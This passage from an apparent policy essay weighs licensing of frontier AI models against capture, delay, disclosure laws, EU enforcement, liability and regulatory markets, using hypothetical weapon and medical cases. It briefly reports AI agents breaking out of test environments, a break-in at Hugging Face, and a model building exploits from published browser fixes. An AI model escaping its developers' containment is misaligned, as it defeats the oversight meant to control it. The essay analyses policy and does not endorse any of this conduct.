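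Rules on hosting look more promising. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, so American law applies to both Airbnb and the servers' owner. Congress could forbid cloud companies and large businesses from running unlicensed models above some capability threshold. The licence applicant would not have to be the developer. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA deals with a drug's "sponsor", the firm that files the application, which is not necessarily the one that discovered the molecule. An American cloud company could likewise sponsor Kimi, pay for the tests and take responsibility for the results.

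A licensing requirement would be disruptive if it applied to models already in use. DoorDash estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The requirement could keep most businesses within the licensing system, but not attackers with private copies of models.

The chairmen ask for less than this. They would bar Chinese models only from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would make any later hosting rule much easier to enforce. They recommend an American open-weight programme as well. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to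 give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reported in September. American open models would give companies an alternative, but a licensing law would have to approve them quickly enough for companies to choose them.

### The case for speed and the case for delay

Critics of licensing want regulators to count the people who would have benefited from a delayed product. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, an early beta blocker that the FDA approved about three years after Europeans could get it. Approval for high blood pressure took roughly another decade. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials have reason to be too cautious, because they are blamed when a bad drug kills people but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a good one.

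The second propranolol delay was less harmful than it sounds, because doctors could prescribe the drug off-label once it was on sale. The point about blame is stronger and applies at least as well to AI. A regulator would face hearings if it approved a model that was then used in an attack, but it would be harder to blame for a delay, since no patient could prove that a model still under review would have caught her cancer.

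People who favour delay reply that defences take time. Anthropic limited its Mythos preview to selected organisations. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to everyone about five months later. Repairs must also reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what each repair was for and built an attack on the unrepaired browser.

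Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight progress has made it pointless to hold such abilities back. But a five-month head start is still useful if defenders have the model and use it. A regulator that kept Alder from everybody for five months would give defenders no head start. This supports giving defenders early access, but only until attackers have something similar.

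In "Regulating Transformative Technologies", the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises productivity across many industries but might cause a disaster. In their model, industries may be unable to abandon the technology once they adopt it, and people become less worried as time passes without a disaster, so the best path is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the damage would be proportional to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

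In the basic version of this model, people learn about the risk by waiting, whether or not anybody uses the technology. But regulators learn much of what they need to know about AI from its use, which weakens the case for keeping an AI model from everyone. The paper's model also supports gradual adoption that varies by industry. A staged release is much closer to that than a licence that takes an AI model from no users to 50 million in a day.

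The economist Charles Jones shows that how long it is best to run a dangerous AI depends heavily on attitudes to risk. In one of his examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual chance of human extinction. Under one standard assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value, it is best to run the AI for about 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, the best period falls to four or five years.

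These models treat adoption as a single decision for a whole society, but a licence for public release would delay adoption only by the public. While Alder was awaiting a licence, its developer could keep using it to write code, run experiments and train its successor. The review would not directly slow the developer's research, though the lost revenue might. If Anthropic's 84-day interval were typical, a 12-month review could leave the public four generations behind the models inside the laboratory. The break-even rule also shouldn't credit such a review with preventing accidents that happen before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

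## The risk that incumbents capture the regulator

Testing and delay cost every applicant money, but an established company can still gain from a rule that costs its competitors more. Many critics of licensing therefore expect the largest developers to steer the regulator, which economists call regulatory capture.

The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. An industry with political power will usually prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, and that the number of licensed truck carriers fell while would-be truckers filed over 5,000 applications a year.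 ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, explains that voters allow this because a few producers with a lot at stake can organise much more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

Stigler's rule is too sweeping, and a retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a more careful test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good.

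Capture is hard to prove because a rule can favour established firms even when nobody has captured the regulator. In Carpenter's 2004 model of drug approval, an honest regulator approves the first drug for a disease faster than later ones because patients press hardest for approval when they have no treatment. Early entrants therefore benefit even without influencing the regulator.

### Costs that weigh most on small firms

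Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests, staff and legal work. That is 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.1% for one that takes in $20 billion. If both would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the licence takes 40% of the smaller company's profit and 1% of the larger one's. Waiting for approval also hurts small firms more. Anthropic had older models to sell while Fable was offline, but a start-up whose only model was awaiting approval would have nothing to sell.

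The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how incumbents can gain market share by "raising their rivals' costs". Sincere campaigners may help them by persuading lawmakers that an industry needs controls, which lobbyists then shape. A licensing law could therefore have honest supporters and still protect incumbents.

Drug regulation provides some evidence that licensing can favor large incumbents. Henry Grabowski and John Vernon reported in 1976 that 51 companies introduced a new chemical entity in the United States in 1957–61, before the 1962 drug law, but only 23 did in 1967–71. The four leading firms' share of new-drug sales rose from 46% to 61%. Some of this concentration would have happened anyway, since fewer new drugs means fewer companies with one to sell. Lacy Glenn Thomas partly addressed this problem in 1990 by using Britain as a comparison. He found that FDA rules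 severely reduced small firms' research productivity, while large firms suffered a moderate decline and made up for it with higher sales because they had fewer competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Sam Peltzman also thinks large firms bear the FDA's costs far better than small innovators.

A 2010 survey led by Josh Makower put the average cost of bringing a high-risk medical device to market at $94 million, including $75 million for stages linked to the FDA. The industry sponsored the survey and most companies did not answer it, so the figures may be too high. Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first device of a new type spent about seven months longer in review than later ones, and that small firms were less likely to be first. AI might differ because the first applicants would mostly be the largest developers. They would face the delays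 caused by the regulator's inexperience, and smaller firms could later use the tests developed during those reviews.

Market concentration rose after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, even though the law doesn't require companies to get a licence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

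Large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken that law, so their gain from it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test of intent. Their gain is still a warning for anyone designing a licence, because a regulator can unintentionally entrench the biggest firms even when they haven't asked for it.

The cost of a licence would deter new AI developers most when their other costs are low. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) said that worries about regulatory barriers don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". A $20 million licence would add only 2% to the cost of such a run. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year and computing prices stay the same, training a model with the same capability would cost about $28 million after two years, and the licence would add 72%. A fixed licensing cost would therefore do little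 to stop a new company from competing at the frontier, but much more to stop one that wanted to sell an older level of capability cheaply. A regulator could offer the latter a shorter review, since the regulator would already have experience with models of that strength.

### Rules, information and staff

Companies can also shape a standard so that it matches what they already do. Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The channels of influence that came up most often included:

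| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Offering a company's own safety policy as a model for the law |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Paying for research centres and supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating the people who build AI as the only real experts |

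A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want lawmakers to write the companies' existing practices into law. These companies would then avoid new spending, while their competitors would have to match those practices.

American state laws have followed roughly this pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the think tank CSIS, finds that modest bills which mirrored industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 required outside evaluation, but both bills lost that requirement before becoming law. It had met fierce opposition in New York. Illinois did pass a law requiring outside evaluation. Whether the deletions amount to capture depends on what the public interest required, and a legislator could reasonably have doubted in 2025 that there were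 enough competent auditors.

The details of a licensing test could decide who can compete. A rule that every developer must monitor its users would suit companies that host their models and shut out anyone who publishes weights. The rule might still be justified, because monitoring is one of the few defences against persistent attackers. To judge whether it is justified or only protects incumbents, a regulator would have to ask which harm it prevents and whether another method would prevent that harm equally well.

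A regulator would find it hard to judge whether to license a model without the companies' help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise turn to experts, most of whom work for the companies. A staffer quoted by Wei and colleagues compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A company can influence officials without lying, by choosing which results to show and which questions to treat as technical.

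The same shortage affects hiring. von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, notes that borrowing staff from companies builds a regulator's expertise but raises concerns about a revolving door. In 2016, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad studied FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry.

That figure does not show that the reviewers were lenient. Better evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, where Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents tended to be of lower quality. An AI regulator might be more exposed to this problem than the patent office, because a handful of companies would be both the main applicants and the main other employers for its staff.

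### Money and lobbying

Industry money can reach a regulator through review fees like the FDA's. Wei and colleagues also heard that outside funders pay for some technical posts in government. One interviewee thought that more technical staff in Congress made the most extreme regulation less likely. That could mean that industry had bought influence, or that better-informed offices write better bills.

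The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered that year were with industry. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million.

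These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on and do not show whether it wanted stricter or looser AI rules. Election spending is a clearer sign of what companies want. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group with over $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The leading developers evidently disagree about what they want from regulators.

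Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and most did not think American AI policy was already captured. The interviews are almost three years old, and one expert dismissed regulatory moats because developers had not yet commercialised their products, which is no longer true.

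### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI has changed its position on licensing several times:

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman asks the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI |
| August 2024 | The company opposes SB 1047, a California safety bill, and says Congress should set the rules |
| May 2025 | Altman tells senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
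| June 2026 | The company proposes compulsory federal evaluation with no power to block a release |

*Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act while publicly calling for regulation.

Anthropic has been less consistent. Its June 2026 framework included a release veto, but the draft bill it circulated that autumn would have made the veto very hard to use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

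To block a model, Hashim writes, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

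*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model on sale. Hashim considers the draft better than FRONTIER on security, containment failures and automated AI research, but much weaker overall.

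Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wants. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what it contains. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that congressional offices had requested the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

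The draft is evidence of an attempt to influence policy, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture because no policy has changed. If Congress had passed it, the case for capture would be fairly strong, especially on self-certified evaluators, which are hard to defend as serving the public interest. The capture would have worked by weakening the rules, though, since the draft contains little that would keep new competitors out.

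### Whether incumbents want a licence

If incumbents seek licensing, that fits Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, and lawmakers should be suspicious of expensive requirements that have no clear effect on safety. If incumbents resist licensing, a licensing law is poor evidence of capture, and lawmakers should watch for exemptions, low pass marks and underfunded testers. Critics sometimes accuse incumbents of both seeking and resisting licensing. Both can be true at different times, because a company may oppose a law until it looks inevitable and then try to influence its terms.

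A profit-seeking company would support licensing if it expected to gain more from weaker competition than it lost through compliance, delay and the risk of refusal. In May 2023 OpenAI had a clear lead and few serious rivals, so it could have gained a lot from weaker competition. By 2026 a licence would do little to hold back Chinese open-weight models, and the Fable episode had shown how much a government's objection could hurt a company. Self-interest could therefore have led OpenAI to support licensing in 2023 and oppose it in 2026. CSIS suggests another explanation, that politics in Washington had turned against regulation by then. Altman may also have meant what he said each time.

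*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades. It sees a greater risk from the many other groups that AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, which could press a central regulator to restrict it. Stigler's own evidence supports this. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Similarly, a medical association could try to keep chatbots from giving advice by asking for a safety condition that no chatbot could meet.

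### Few firms or many

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation depends partly on having a few large firms, which can afford departments to produce reports and answer questions. Cheaper training could bring in smaller developers, which the two expect to be less able to comply. If licensing costs keep those developers out, the regulator's work gets easier, but the public may not welcome the reduced competition.

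Capture is also easier when there are few firms. Five companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than 50, and a regulator that depends on five applicants for information has fewer ways to check what each one tells it. The regulator will also find it harder to refuse a license if hospitals and government offices rely on the applicant's models and have few alternatives.

An earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) suggested that laboratories might monitor one another, and left the risk of capture as an open question. Rivals have the skill to find each other's faults but also a motive to exaggerate them, so a regulator would have to reproduce a reported fault before acting on it. Amazon's report on Fable shows how much effect such a complaint can have, although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic as well as a developer of its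 own models.

Judging by the drug industry, the number of firms need not be as low as five. Carpenter and Ezell describe that industry as having many firms but not an unmanageable number, with far fewer working on any one disease. Drug regulation has also not always moved towards what companies would find easiest. European regulators used to demand less rigorous experiments and accept summaries of the data, but they moved towards the stricter American approach.

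### Capture by politicians

Politicians could also trade approvals for favors. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that an AI regulator could punish companies the government dislikes, and that the temptation would be greater because models produce speech. China already requires models to pass a registration test that covers political content before release. A president could also reward a friendly company without refusing anyone, by approving its model three weeks before a rival's.

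*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) observes that proposals for AI regulation rarely treat the regulator itself as the threat. It cites how quickly federal policy has changed since Trump revoked Biden's order, and concludes that nobody can assume a government's goals will match the goals of safety. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after a dispute over military uses of its models, a few months before the export-control order. Hashim thinks the leaked bill reads like the work of a company protecting itself from a "capricious" executive.

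Outsiders would struggle to detect favouritism from the decisions alone. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year and the regulator refuses two of the 20 at random. Both refusals will fall on the same company about 16% of the time (3/19). A biased regulator that refused two models from a company it disliked would therefore be hard to tell from an impartial one, unless it had to explain its decisions.

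### Which safeguards would help

Revenue thresholds are the simplest way to protect small firms, but they exempt some dangerous models and are themselves open to capture. Stigler noted that small firms often get more from politics than their market share would suggest. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The French start-up Mistral lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act with the help of Cédric O, a co-founder and former minister.

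A better approach is to make the tests cheaper without reducing what they cover. The FDA charges small device makers a quarter of the usual fee, which for a high-risk device in 2025 meant about $135,000 instead of $541,000. The discount is tiny compared with the $75 million in Makower's survey, so a regulator would help more by running the expensive tests itself. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also suggests free compliance software and grants for academic and non-profit developers.

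Requiring the regulator to publish reasons for its licensing decisions would make both industry capture and political favouritism harder. Officials would have to say which test a model failed, and rivals could check whether their own models had passed with the same result. Some details of weapons tests would have to stay secret, but a judge or a congressional committee could see them. The regulator should also publish a record of its meetings with companies. Researchers could calculate the 77% figure for Brussels only because officials there register such meetings.

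Court review protects companies from politicians, but Anthropic's draft shows how it can also favor them at the public's expense. The company reasonably wanted a judge involved after the government's unexplained order against Fable. But a court that owes no deference to expert testers and is told to consider only the harm from blocking a model would probably let some dangerous models through. A fairer law would require the court to weigh the harm from releasing the model as well, and would let an emergency order stand while the court decided. It could also let someone other than a developer challenge an approval.

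Limits on moving between the regulator and industry make it harder to recruit testers, and few people are qualified for the work. A five-year ban on working for any developer would deter many of the people the regulator needs. A shorter ban on joining a company whose model the tester had recently examined would address the patent-office problem more directly, particularly if the regulator also rotated testers between companies.

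Public funding would end companies' control over the agency's budget, but it would give politicians more, and they could cut the budget if the agency refused a model they favoured. A levy at a rate fixed by law, which the agency could spend without yearly approval, would give both companies and politicians less control. Companies should pay the levy whether or not their models pass, and should have no say in how the agency spends it.

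The July FRONTIER text adds a yearly report on whether the verification organisations remain independent of the developers. The report would come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress and could criticise the regulator as well as the auditors because it does not answer to the Commerce Secretary. To be useful, the report would need to show each organisation's income from each client, where its staff later worked, and how often a second tester reached a different result. The report would reveal conflicts of interest but not prevent them, so the regulator would also need the power to assign the auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

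## What a release veto adds to other rules

Many people who worry about regulatory capture and delay still want governments to regulate AI companies. They object to one part of licensing, the release veto, the legal power to stop a model's release. They would rather governments made developers publish safety plans, undergo audits, pay for the harm they cause, or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

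Two invented cases help compare these rules with a licence. In the weapon case, Alder gives a small group serious help with a biological weapon, which the group uses to kill 100,000 people eight months after Alder's release. In the medical case, 20 million users a year ask Alder about their health and get slightly worse advice than they would have found elsewhere. The worse advice puts one in 10,000 of them, or 2,000 people, in hospital, which costs $40 million at $20,000 a stay.

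### The case against prior approval

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that "Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks". They see licensing as a form of non-proliferation, an attempt to keep a technology in a few hands. They doubt that governments could enforce it, because many people know how to build these models and training keeps getting cheaper. If licensing did work, most products would depend on a few companies' models, and a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products. They prefer to strengthen defences against specific attacks. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders, which would help in the weapon case whichever model the attackers used.

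The enforcement argument has held up well, since open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. The concentration argument is weaker, because about five companies already dominate the frontier without any licensing law. A veto can also provide time to build better defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor still opposed non-proliferation in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and argued for making society more resilient to AI's harms. That November they published a list of points on which they agreed with *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid and dangerous progress. Both sides supported transparency and audits. They also agreed that AI matching humans at nearly everything would not be a "normal technology" if it arrived soon, so Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing depends partly on how fast AI advances.

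In "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues are more concerned with whether a government could run a licensing system. They point out that licensing requires an agreed standard and officials with the expertise to apply it, and that it could reduce competition. They are nearly as critical of the alternatives. Disclosure achieves little if nobody can check what companies publish, they argue, and auditors need standards and oversight of their own. They recommend building up government expertise and collecting reports of harm. Two of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Rishi Bommasani, worked on a 2025 report for California's governor that recommended transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

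### Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits

California's SB 53 drew on that report. Dunne (2026) thinks SB 53 and two later laws form a deliberately coordinated set. SB 53 covers transparency, New York's RAISE Act adds an oversight office to receive incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. The three laws share their core duties and most of their definitions.

All three laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it responds. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. The terms in the table come from GovBuddy's *SB 53*, which reproduces the enacted text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*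 and the EU's AI Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed over 10^25 operations; officials can add others |
| Revenue that triggers the fullest duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
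| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official assesses the model.

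Suppose Alder's developer finds before release that Alder can help with a biological weapon. The developer would have to mention this in its published summary, although it could redact details for public safety. If its own framework rules out releasing such a model, releasing it anyway would break the law, and in California the attorney general could seek up to $1 million in penalties. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

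It would not have to file an incident report until much later, because finding a dangerous ability is not a "critical safety incident" under any of the three laws. Help with weapons counts only after it has caused harm. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which probably explains why SB 53 did not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. An employee could warn the attorney general before Alder's release, and SB 53 protects safety staff who do so. That may be the best chance of preventing the attack under these laws, but none of them lets the attorney general block the release.

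New York nearly banned some model releases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the version of the RAISE Act passed by the legislature in June 2025 "would bar model releases that pose certain risks". The governor then negotiated an amendment, described in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the final text has no such ban. Even the June version was not a licensing law, because it did not require an official to approve a model before release.

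Illinois's annual audit has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer whose framework tolerated Alder's help with weapons could pass. If the developer released Alder just after an audit, the next audit would come four months after the attack.

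None of the three laws covers the medical case, in which bad advice puts 2,000 people in hospital over a year. They define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control.

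### Restricting a model already on the market

The EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any state law, as CSIS notes. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include risks to public health. Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm.

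Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 93 lets it request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that refuses these requests. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

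In the weapon case, the Commission could act on a test result before anyone was hurt, which is a large advantage over the state laws. But Alder would already be on sale, and withdrawing it would not take back instructions the group had saved, so the outcome would depend on whether officials or attackers moved first.

The Commission's first cases have moved slowly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January. They concern the agents that broke out of test environments over the summer. The Commission sent its first requests for information in October, about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and the break-ins happened during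 tests. Officials would presumably move faster if they had evidence that a model had helped with a weapon, but the Commission describes talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

The medical case suits this power better, because the harm builds up gradually and a correction prevents the rest. If the Commission required a fix after six months, it would prevent about half of the first year's 2,000 hospital stays. But someone would have to notice the problem first. For example, a company that had built a health app on Alder could report the developer through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. It might still be hard to call slightly bad advice a serious concern.

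### Liability after harm

Under liability rules, victims can sue a developer to make it pay for the harm it caused. A court examines only the use that went wrong, so legislators do not have to list a model's uses in advance. This avoids the objection that a general-purpose model has no specific intended use to evaluate. A developer that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

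In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when liability works. It works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators, as AI developers generally do. It works badly when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability fails in the weapon case because the developer could not pay for the harm, and in the medical case because suing would be difficult.

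If a precaution reduces the chance of a disaster by Δp, the disaster costs L and the company is worth W, the precaution saves the company at most

Δp × min(L, W)

US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so 100,000 deaths come to $1.3 trillion. Suppose Alder's developer is worth $200 billion and a precaution would reduce the chance of the attack by 1 in 1,000. The precaution would be worth $1.3 billion to the public, but fear of lawsuits would persuade the developer to spend at most $200 million on it. If the attack happened and the victims won in court, they would get at most about 15% of what they were owed. They might not win, because a court could hold only the attackers responsible, or investigators might never learn which model had helped.

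Compulsory insurance narrows the gap only a little. American nuclear operators share cover of roughly $16 billion for an accident, just over 1% of $1.3 trillion, and their reactors need licences as well. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers punitive damages for smaller, related accidents, so that a developer pays for the catastrophe it risked while it still has the money. That would be a real improvement, but only if a smaller accident happens first.

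In the medical case, the developer could easily pay $40 million, but hardly anyone could prove a claim. If one in ten users would have gone into hospital that year anyway, the 20 million users would have 2 million ordinary stays and 2,000 extra ones. The chance that Alder caused a particular patient's stay would be about 0.1%, whereas a civil court normally requires more than 50%. A patient with a record of an obviously dangerous answer might win, but most of the 2,000 would never know that Alder had harmed them.

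The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and let courts presume a causal link when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. But the claimant still has to show that the link is likely, so the rules would not help most of these patients.

### Regulatory markets

In "Regulatory Markets" (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write and enforce its own rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes. They would have more freedom than private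 testers in a licensing system, who apply the government's standard.

This could work well in the medical case. The government might require that fewer than 1 in 1,000 sampled health conversations contain harmful errors, as judged by doctors. One regulator might then require Alder to ask users more questions, while another might require a separate model to check Alder's answers. Officials could compare the results.

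In the weapon case, the government could not tell whether a regulator was careful from the fact that no attack had happened. Suppose a careless regulator leaves a 2% chance of an attack each year and a careful one leaves 0.2%. The careless regulator has a 90% chance of going five years without an attack (0.98^5), and the careful one has a 99% chance. Companies would have reason to choose whichever was cheaper, and years might pass before the government learned that it should have revoked a regulator's licence. The government could judge regulators by the results of hazard tests instead, but it would then be setting most of the standard itself, as it would under ordinary licensing.

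### The two cases under each rule

| Rule | When it acts | Evidence | Weapon case | Medical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and incident reports | At release, then after harm | The developer's own tests | Gives a warning but cannot stop the release | Not covered |
| Annual audit | Once a year | Whether the developer followed its framework | Helps only if the developer broke its own rules and the audit comes in time | Not covered |
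| Restriction after release | Once officials have grounds for concern | Evaluations, incidents and complaints | Can prevent the attack until the group has what it needs | Can prevent further harm |
| Liability | After harm | Proof that Alder caused it | Compensates at most 15% | Affordable, but few victims can prove a claim |
| Regulatory market | Continuously | Measured outcomes | Attacks are too rare to measure | Works if doctors can grade the answers |
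| Licence with a hazard test | Before release | Tests of the finished model | Can prevent the attack if the test finds the help | Not tested |

The veto makes the most difference in the weapon case because it lets officials act on a test result before the group has access to Alder. The veto won't prevent the harm if the test fails to detect the danger or the group can get the same help from an open-weight model.

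A licence would add little in the medical case, even if it covered medical advice. Researchers would need about 140 million people in each half of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hospital stays from 10% to 10.01%, and Alder expects only 50 million users. Doctors could grade Alder's answers before release, but they could also do so afterwards, using questions that people had actually asked. The harm to each person is small enough, and the total harm reversible enough, for a regulator to correct it as it appears.

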